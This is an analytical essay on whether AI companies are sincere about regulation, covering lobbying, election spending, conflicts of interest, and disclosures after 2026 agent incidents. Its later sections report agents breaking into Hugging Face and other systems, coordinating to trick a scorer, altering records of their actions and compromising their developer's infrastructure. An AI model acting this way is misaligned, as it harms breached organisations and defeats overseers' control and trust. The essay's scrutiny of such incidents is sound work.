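Critics on the left and the right expect AI companies to praise regulation in general but resist the bills that would bind them. Letters to legislators, election filings and ownership records are a good way to check, because they show what a company asked for or paid on a given date, though they don't show why. A company can oppose a bill because it is badly drafted and still want regulation. A rough test is whether the company names the changes that would win its support, and then supports the bill if they are made.

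### The European AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a federal agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. Eight days later, in London, he told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still drafting. Within two days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

That June, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high risk" in themselves, a label that brought heavy obligations. The final law mostly gave OpenAI what it wanted. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, because the danger of a general-purpose model depends partly on how people use it. But the European draft would have burdened a product that OpenAI was already selling, while the licences Altman had suggested were only a proposal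 and were meant for more powerful systems.

The EU later wrote a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American company to sign. Anthropic and Google also signed, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law. Its refusal was consistent with Zuckerberg's earlier statements, in which he had never asked for strict rules.

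Altman's message to Washington changed as well. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". Axios (2025) had already noticed that the leading companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. Donald Trump, who wanted fewer rules, had returned to office that January.

### California's SB 1047

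SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The state could have sued a developer whose plan was inadequate, even before anyone was harmed.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it asked for. It wanted companies to decide what went into their own plans, and the state to punish them mainly for publishing no plan or lying about it. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop a proposed regulator, give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and narrow the bill's protection for whistleblowers. The whistleblower request is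 awkward because, in the same month, one of Anthropic's founders admitted that the company's non-disparagement clauses conflicted with its mission.

Anthropic proposed more liability for itself, which an opportunist would be unlikely to do. But liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, and Anthropic says it could not insure itself against a catastrophe. Its proposal would therefore have been least effective against the disasters it says it fears most.

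Legislators adopted many of the changes, and Anthropic (2024) judged that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and what it had asked for. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this". He explained both sides at length but stopped short of asking Newsom to sign.

In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to stay out of what companies did before a disaster. But Amodei wrote in the August letter that year that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once companies knew which precautions worked. In November 2026 he proposed a law under which the government could block a model's training or release. His proposal fits that timeline, even though it looks like a reversal, but it is doubtful that companies know yet which precautions work.

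OpenAI opposed the bill outright on the same day. In a letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because state rules would drive talent away and threaten America's lead. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety plans. It suggested no amendment that would have won its support.

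A company that sincerely prefers federal rules should be pushing for some. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. As OpenAI described them, the bills would support a government safety institute, researchers' access to computing, and AI education, but none would require OpenAI to make its models safer. So in its letter, OpenAI was opposing more than the details of SB 1047, at least for the time being.

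Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report by Nidumolu. Musk supported the bill, calling the decision "a tough call". It would have covered xAI too, so his support was stronger evidence of sincerity than his signature on the 2023 pause letter. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

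### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory in California and requires large developers to report serious incidents. It was close to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so under its proposal the law would have added little to its duties. When the law passed, Meta called it a positive step.

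Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, now writes that the company "has supported" SB 53. That is true of its position in 2026, but the wording doesn't show that in 2025, while the bill could still fail, OpenAI was asking for another way to comply.

New York's RAISE Act, written by state legislator Alex Bores, is a similar law. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised an early version as too broad. After Governor Kathy Hochul narrowed it to resemble California's law, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. The AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta, paid for advertisements against it.

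In Illinois, OpenAI at first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its employees objected, it dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI had argued in a 2024 letter that states should leave frontier safety to Congress, so its support for either bill was unexpected.

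On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In the company's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it was reconsidering because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

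All four bills had already passed the legislature. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that Newsom signed two of them the day OpenAI announced its support. The announcement is therefore very unlikely to have changed his mind about those two. An endorsement in the spring, when amendments were still possible, would have been better evidence of sincerity.

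OpenAI supported a bill in Congress earlier in the process. Less than a week later, it backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier companies to admit outside evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, so the law would mainly bind its rivals and prevent OpenAI from reversing its decision. Its support still went further than what it offered in 2024.

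The companies still disagree about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI wants it for frontier safety once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. Amodei has called federal pre-emption "too blunt". A company could want pre-emption because it sincerely prefers one good national law to several inconsistent ones, or because it expects Congress to pass something weaker than the state laws. OpenAI's condition is useful only if the framework Congress passes is a good one.

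### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, in August 2025 to support candidates friendly to AI. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, followed months later.

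| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $25 million | 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | By October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | February and July 2026 |
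| Dario Amodei | A super PAC that favours AI safeguards | $1 million | Reported in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | California Democratic committees and voter turnout | $900,000 | Days before 3 November 2026 |
| Meta | Its own committees, for state elections | $65 million planned | Reported in February 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Republican campaigns | At least $276 million | July to October 2026 |

The Brockmans' gifts come from federal election filings cited by Gizmodo. The investors' total comes from the same kind of filing, in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) gives the company's two payments of $20 million, and Amodei's own gift is in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The $900,000 comes from a state filing described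 in Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). The New York Times reported Meta's plan. Musk's total is in Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, who also reports that Tom Brown of Anthropic has begun giving to Republican causes. (Musk had many reasons besides AI for wanting Republicans to win, so his total says little about his views on AI.)

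The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him. Jobs and Democracy, a committee backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, which Bores had written.

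The networks became more cautious after that primary. Sledge (2026) analysed federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Their largest spending in those races was $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's run for Congress.

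Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donations on elections. The group can still pay its staff and lobbyists with Anthropic's money and ask other donors to pay for campaigns, so the ban restrains it less than it appears to. Anthropic's gifts weaken one charge against Amodei, that he asks for strict regulation because he expects none to pass. A company that hoped the laws would fail would be unlikely to pay $40 million to groups trying to pass them. The gifts don't show whether he wants the laws for safety or to burden smaller rivals, since he would have reason to spend the money either way.

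Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework but opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". By October 2026 it was spending in at least 48 congressional races, partly to support candidates who oppose regulation, while OpenAI was asking Congress to regulate. By then the Brockmans had backed out of giving the committee a second $25 million. Brockman said it had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). That explanation does not show whether he had changed his mind about the candidates.

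### Was OpenAI candid about Leading the Future?

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said the Brockmans' donations were personal and that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities or "have visibility into their operations". Employees had pressed Lehane about the connection at a tense meeting in May, and some were relieved by the statement.

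OpenAI left out that Lehane had advised on creating the network. It acknowledged to Transformer that he "was consulted" in 2025 but said he had no current involvement. The statement was in the present tense and may be literally accurate. It was still not very candid, because an employee who asked how close the company was to Leading the Future would have wanted to know that the executive answering had helped set it up.

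Transformer's other finding is less certain. Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit affiliated with the network, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. Leamer also said that Leading the Future pays for his group, so he may have been loosely describing Brockman's donation as OpenAI's. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accuses OpenAI of "outright lies", which is more than this evidence supports.

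The network has been opaque. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to questions about this. In November it still had about $30 million, and Public First was planning to make AI an issue in the 2028 elections, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026).

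### The OpenAI Files and the subpoenas

The Tech Oversight Project had already criticised OpenAI in June 2025, when it and another small nonprofit, the Midas Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long collection of concerns about the company's governance, its safety culture and Altman's integrity. The collection draws on lawsuits, open letters, social media and press reports, according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Much of the material was already public, so it adds few new witnesses against Altman and is more useful as an index, especially to his outside investments. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

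Later that year OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena the Midas Project and at least six other nonprofits, most of which had criticised its restructuring. Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. He said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill. OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI demanded a list of everyone who had funded his group.

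Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting Musk's challenge to the restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode and the Midas Project both said he wasn't funding them. It was fair for a company that Musk was suing to ask this, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI also asked for documents about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's donations. Joshua Achiam, who later testified to Altman's honesty, wrote publicly, "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

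The documents show that OpenAI demanded more than it needed to answer its stated question. They can't show whether OpenAI meant to frighten critics or its lawyers just asked for everything, as litigators often do. The effect on a nonprofit with a handful of staff may be much the same in either case.

### Altman's holdings

At the Senate hearing in 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had a tiny indirect stake through an old fund of his former incubator, Y Combinator, and had once had another through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia. He said the remaining stake was insignificant to him. If so, leaving it out hardly changed his account of his wealth, but the senators were trying to find out what he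 stood to gain.

Sam Altman's other investments may have given him a personal stake in OpenAI's business decisions. In 2019, while he was in charge, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a start-up he had invested in. He owned a large stake in Reddit when OpenAI agreed in 2024 to license its content. He has also invested in Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and chaired Oklo, which designs nuclear reactors.

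Altman says, and has repeated under oath in Musk's case, that he stays out of decisions where a conflict might arise. When OpenAI announced the Reddit deal, it disclosed his stake and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. In 2025 he stepped down as Oklo's chairman so that Oklo and OpenAI could discuss working together. These usual remedies work fairly well for a single contract but less well for strategy. Altman can stay out of OpenAI's negotiations with a power company he partly owns, but he can't stay out of deciding how much power OpenAI needs, and higher demand for electricity helps every company that sells it.

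A financial interest like this could tempt Altman, but it doesn't show why he acts as he does. He would probably want more computing power even if he had never invested in energy, and he may have invested in energy because he expected AI to need it. The conflict is a reason for someone else to check his decisions, whatever his motive.

### Anthropic's founders and the Gulf

All seven of Anthropic's founders own shares directly, and the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. At that price, a 1% stake is worth $20 billion. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with a 1% stake would then keep $4 billion, which is still a fortune, but someone who cared only about money would not give up the other $16 billion.

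The giving is so far only a promise, and the founders can choose who receives the money and when. The promise also removes less of the temptation than it seems to, because a founder who plans to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has as much reason to want a high share price as one who plans to spend it on himself. He may also find it easier to justify what he does to raise the price.

Amodei was unusually frank about such a compromise in a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired obtained. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before. He told employees that the company would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, that this would probably enrich "dictators", and that he was "not thrilled about it". He argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that "No bad person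 should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Qatar's state investment fund bought shares that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped to lead a larger round in February 2026. Amodei still opposed building big data centres in such countries, but he distinguished this from taking their governments' money without giving them control. The distinction is real, but he has justified Anthropic's work partly by the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers, and he said Anthropic needed the money to keep up. He was candid with his employees about this and told them he expected to be accused of hypocrisy, and the public found out because one of them leaked the message.

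### OpenAI's delayed share sale

In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027 because of safety concerns, WYSO reports. The connection isn't obvious, since a company can delay selling shares without delaying any models. The best argument for a connection is that public shareholders would push OpenAI to release models faster, when Altman was saying that it must be willing not to release them at all.

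There are less flattering explanations. More than 15 states and a senator were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A prospectus would have had to describe the attack and the investigations, and investors might have paid less for the shares as a result. If Altman's stake is as small as he says, waiting also cost him little, and less than it cost employees and early investors who had hoped to sell.

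Anthropic was in a similar position, though its incidents were smaller. It disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system the same week Altman announced the delay. The company went public ten weeks later. Either Altman worried more than Amodei about what shareholders would do to his company, or OpenAI had more to explain to them.

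## What companies disclosed and paused after safety incidents

OpenAI first admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face. Agents at Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside systems without permission that year. The incidents are a useful test of candour because each company had something embarrassing to report and didn't choose when it happened.

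### When the companies knew and whom they told

A company may report an incident late because it was slow to notice, or because it noticed and kept quiet. Only keeping quiet is a failure of candour, though noticing late may be more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless they know when the company found out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned, and from whom |
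|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | About 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | June | No date found | 10 September | No date found |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | No date found | No date found | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta | August | No date found | No date found | No date found |
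| Google | May, in a test | No date found | No date found | September, from a press report that Google then confirmed |

Nine of the 20 dates are missing, and only the Hugging Face case has a date on which the company knew about the incident. The only date found for Meta is August, which may be when the incident became public rather than when it happened.

OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack but quick to admit responsibility. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and published it a day later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it was responsible when it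 asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then about ten days had passed since the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI's prompt admission is only modest evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly and might have identified the source on its own, so staying silent would have been risky.

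The Australian case looks worse. In June, OpenAI's agents got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government between 72 and 101 days later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts this disclosure among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have reported the intrusion promptly if it discovered it while reviewing old records, but if its staff knew in June, they kept it from a government for more than two months. The day before it told Australia, OpenAI had asked Congress to require companies to report their incidents.

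Anthropic disclosed its own breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission had made the question hard to avoid. Anadolu Agency dates the earliest breach to April, so Anthropic either missed it or withheld it for about three months. It is plausible that Anthropic missed it, because the company says the Claude models involved were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

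Google did worst at informing the public because it confirmed a May incident only after journalists had found it. It may have told the affected organisation privately long before, or thought the incident too minor to announce.

xAI is missing from the table, which is poor evidence that its agents behaved any better. A company finds such incidents only if it looks for them, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

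### First accounts and later ones

In its first account, OpenAI said its models had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to a cybersecurity test they were taking, Fortune (2026) reported that day. That account makes the incident sound like cheating. Two days later, Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

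The report appeared on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers for any task. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and some altered records of what they had done. WYSO reports that at most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

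The later account is more alarming, because hundreds of agents working together to hide cheating are harder to supervise than a few that look up answers. But the difference doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone in July. When it wrote the first account, it had known about its own role for one day. It then invited METR and Redwood in and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. METR called this "an excellent precedent".

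OpenAI also published facts that hurt it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the tests. The company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An opportunist would prefer to omit these facts, unless he expected investigators to find them anyway.

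OpenAI was less open about other parts of the episode. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It gave few details about this compromise and brought in no outside investigators to examine it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who refused OpenAI's exit terms, considers the compromise "much more concerning" than the attack on Hugging Face, because agents that control their developer's systems could interfere with attempts to stop them.

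OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the company's response afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, half-jokingly called the review a "slop-vestigation" because his team had relied so heavily on AI to read the records. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents and did not answer her question about them.

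Other researchers found that a group of OpenAI's agents, probably a separate one, had escaped from May onwards and turned a German website into a message board. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about the activity and never disclosed it, which would be more serious than disclosing it late. But they were outside the company and inferred what it knew, and OpenAI did not respond when NPR asked about the website.

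In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's report includes no reply from OpenAI to the suit. The count of 80 is the plaintiff's, and it could include anything from a break-in to an agent that briefly contacted a website it shouldn't have.

Nobody can yet compare Anthropic's first account with an independent one. METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but no published result was found by early December. No independent account was found for Meta or Google either. So OpenAI's account looks the most flawed partly because outsiders have checked it most closely.

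Few laws required the companies to disclose any of this. California's reporting rule has a high threshold, and The Next Web doubts that Europe's rules cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in July. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research said the public relies on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that "they are doing neither". Apollo has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells AI model testing, and two months later it agreed to work inside OpenAI. But Alan Chan of GovAI makes a similar point. He says companies often run unreleased models with safeguards switched off, so the safety tests they publish may not reflect how they use the models internally.

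### What stopped, and for how long

Both companies also halted some of their work. The table includes Meta's delay of a model, which Zuckerberg attributed to safety and security concerns. Reinforcement learning, which appears in several rows, trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Released around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
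| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models | No end date found | GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra, later |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, its own cyber tests, and riskier reinforcement learning | Briefly for its own tests; several weeks for the training | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September |
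| Meta, by September | The release of a Muse model | No length found | Muse Glimmer, in August |

No outside confirmation was found for any of these pauses. The companies disclosed them themselves, except in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public learned about from The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's August pause is weak evidence of its leaders' motives. It had just discovered that its agents had attacked another company, and an opportunist afraid of a second attack would also have stopped to fix the problem. Customers would hardly have noticed, since GPT-6 Astra started to reach them six days after the large run resumed. (OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It described that incident the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack.)

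The September pause was broader and had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot it wasn't supposed to reach, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI later claimed the pause had a "real competitive cost", The Free Press Journal reports, but has put no figure on it. The company was also facing its second public embarrassment in three months.

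The case of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the earlier hypothetical leader who cancels a finished product for safety but might also have been sued over it. OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits, and it also had a commercial motive. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and few businesses would want such an agent. Gray Swan's tracker already includes the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI lost some months of sales at most.

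Anthropic mostly stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. Its models had broken into other organisations during cyber tests, so continuing those tests unchanged would have been reckless. Halting outside tests also meant that outsiders learned less about its unreleased models for a while, though TechRadar lists new Claude models among September's releases. Pausing the riskier training environments is better evidence of caution, because it slows the development of later models. Anthropic had already dropped its general pledge to pause, in February, so it wasn't simply following that pledge.

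Meta's delay makes the other pauses weaker evidence of fear. Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. If a leader who doesn't fear catastrophe will still hold back a flawed model, then holding one back is little evidence that Altman or Amodei fears catastrophe.

### Did anyone delay a model for the sake of pacing?

TechRadar complained that no company backing Amodei's plan had named a model it would delay, which was fair at the time. The site wrote that pacing could mean "almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it". Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched new models that month. They controlled their own release dates, so they didn't need a law to start pacing them.

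OpenAI partly answered this two weeks later, when it shelved a named model that it had planned to release in a specific month. The pauses also weaken any claim that the companies gave up nothing. But a company that holds back a faulty model is doing what any careful manufacturer would. Pacing in Amodei's sense would mean holding back a model that works, to give safety research or other institutions time to catch up. As of early December, no company was found to have named a model it was delaying for that reason.

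Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one comes closest. The waiting period is fixed and applies even if nothing is wrong with the model. But it does not delay any release, and only Anthropic can currently check whether the company waits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals.

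OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. That right is editorial control, so Amodei's promise applies at best to evaluators Anthropic has already worked with.

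The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, a looser arrangement than the $1 billion fee that The American Conservative described. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. No later information was found about Faculty's access or results.

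OpenAI has got further: on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This work could eventually help outsiders check a claim that such a run has stopped.

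Apollo's terms with OpenAI let OpenAI withhold a great deal, but make it hard to hide that it has done so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI can't make Apollo change its conclusions just because it dislikes them. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but Apollo may explain how that weakens its report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

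The evaluators still have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

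Employees also have a reason to be careful about what they say. In early October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, think they were fired because of how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared, but either way the firings could discourage their former colleagues from talking to Apollo. Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

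Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let in good evaluators without being forced to, but says this doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its White House commitments and didn't mention the pledge. He is right about the shortfall, since an employee who couldn't read colleagues' messages would struggle to do the job. He slightly overstates how voluntary the move was, because California sued OpenAI the same week. OpenAI has partly kept the pledge so far, and a second phase with broader access could still fulfil it.

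### The standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Rubio-Licht reports that the talks had started earlier, prompted by Hassabis's July essay, so they weren't a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). No launch had been found by 4 December, but the target period had not yet ended.

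Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the body would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The reporting rules could fill many of the gaps in the table of incidents if they required each company to say when it learned of an incident.

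The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order. That effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta isn't expected to be in the first round of assessments. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, chief executive of METR, which already works inside OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but either would start with a connection to a company the body is meant to hold to its standards.

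### The White House accord and other pledges

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor whether their models follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump has praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing".

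On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines under the accord. By 31 December, they are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will check that models don't enter systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As of 4 December, none of these deadlines had passed, and no announcement was found of a company meeting one early.

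Outsiders will be able to see whether a company hires an auditor on time, but they will find it much harder to judge the audit, because the company chooses the auditor and its own board decides whether the company has complied. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test settings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change what companies do unless something obliges companies to fix the faults evaluators find.

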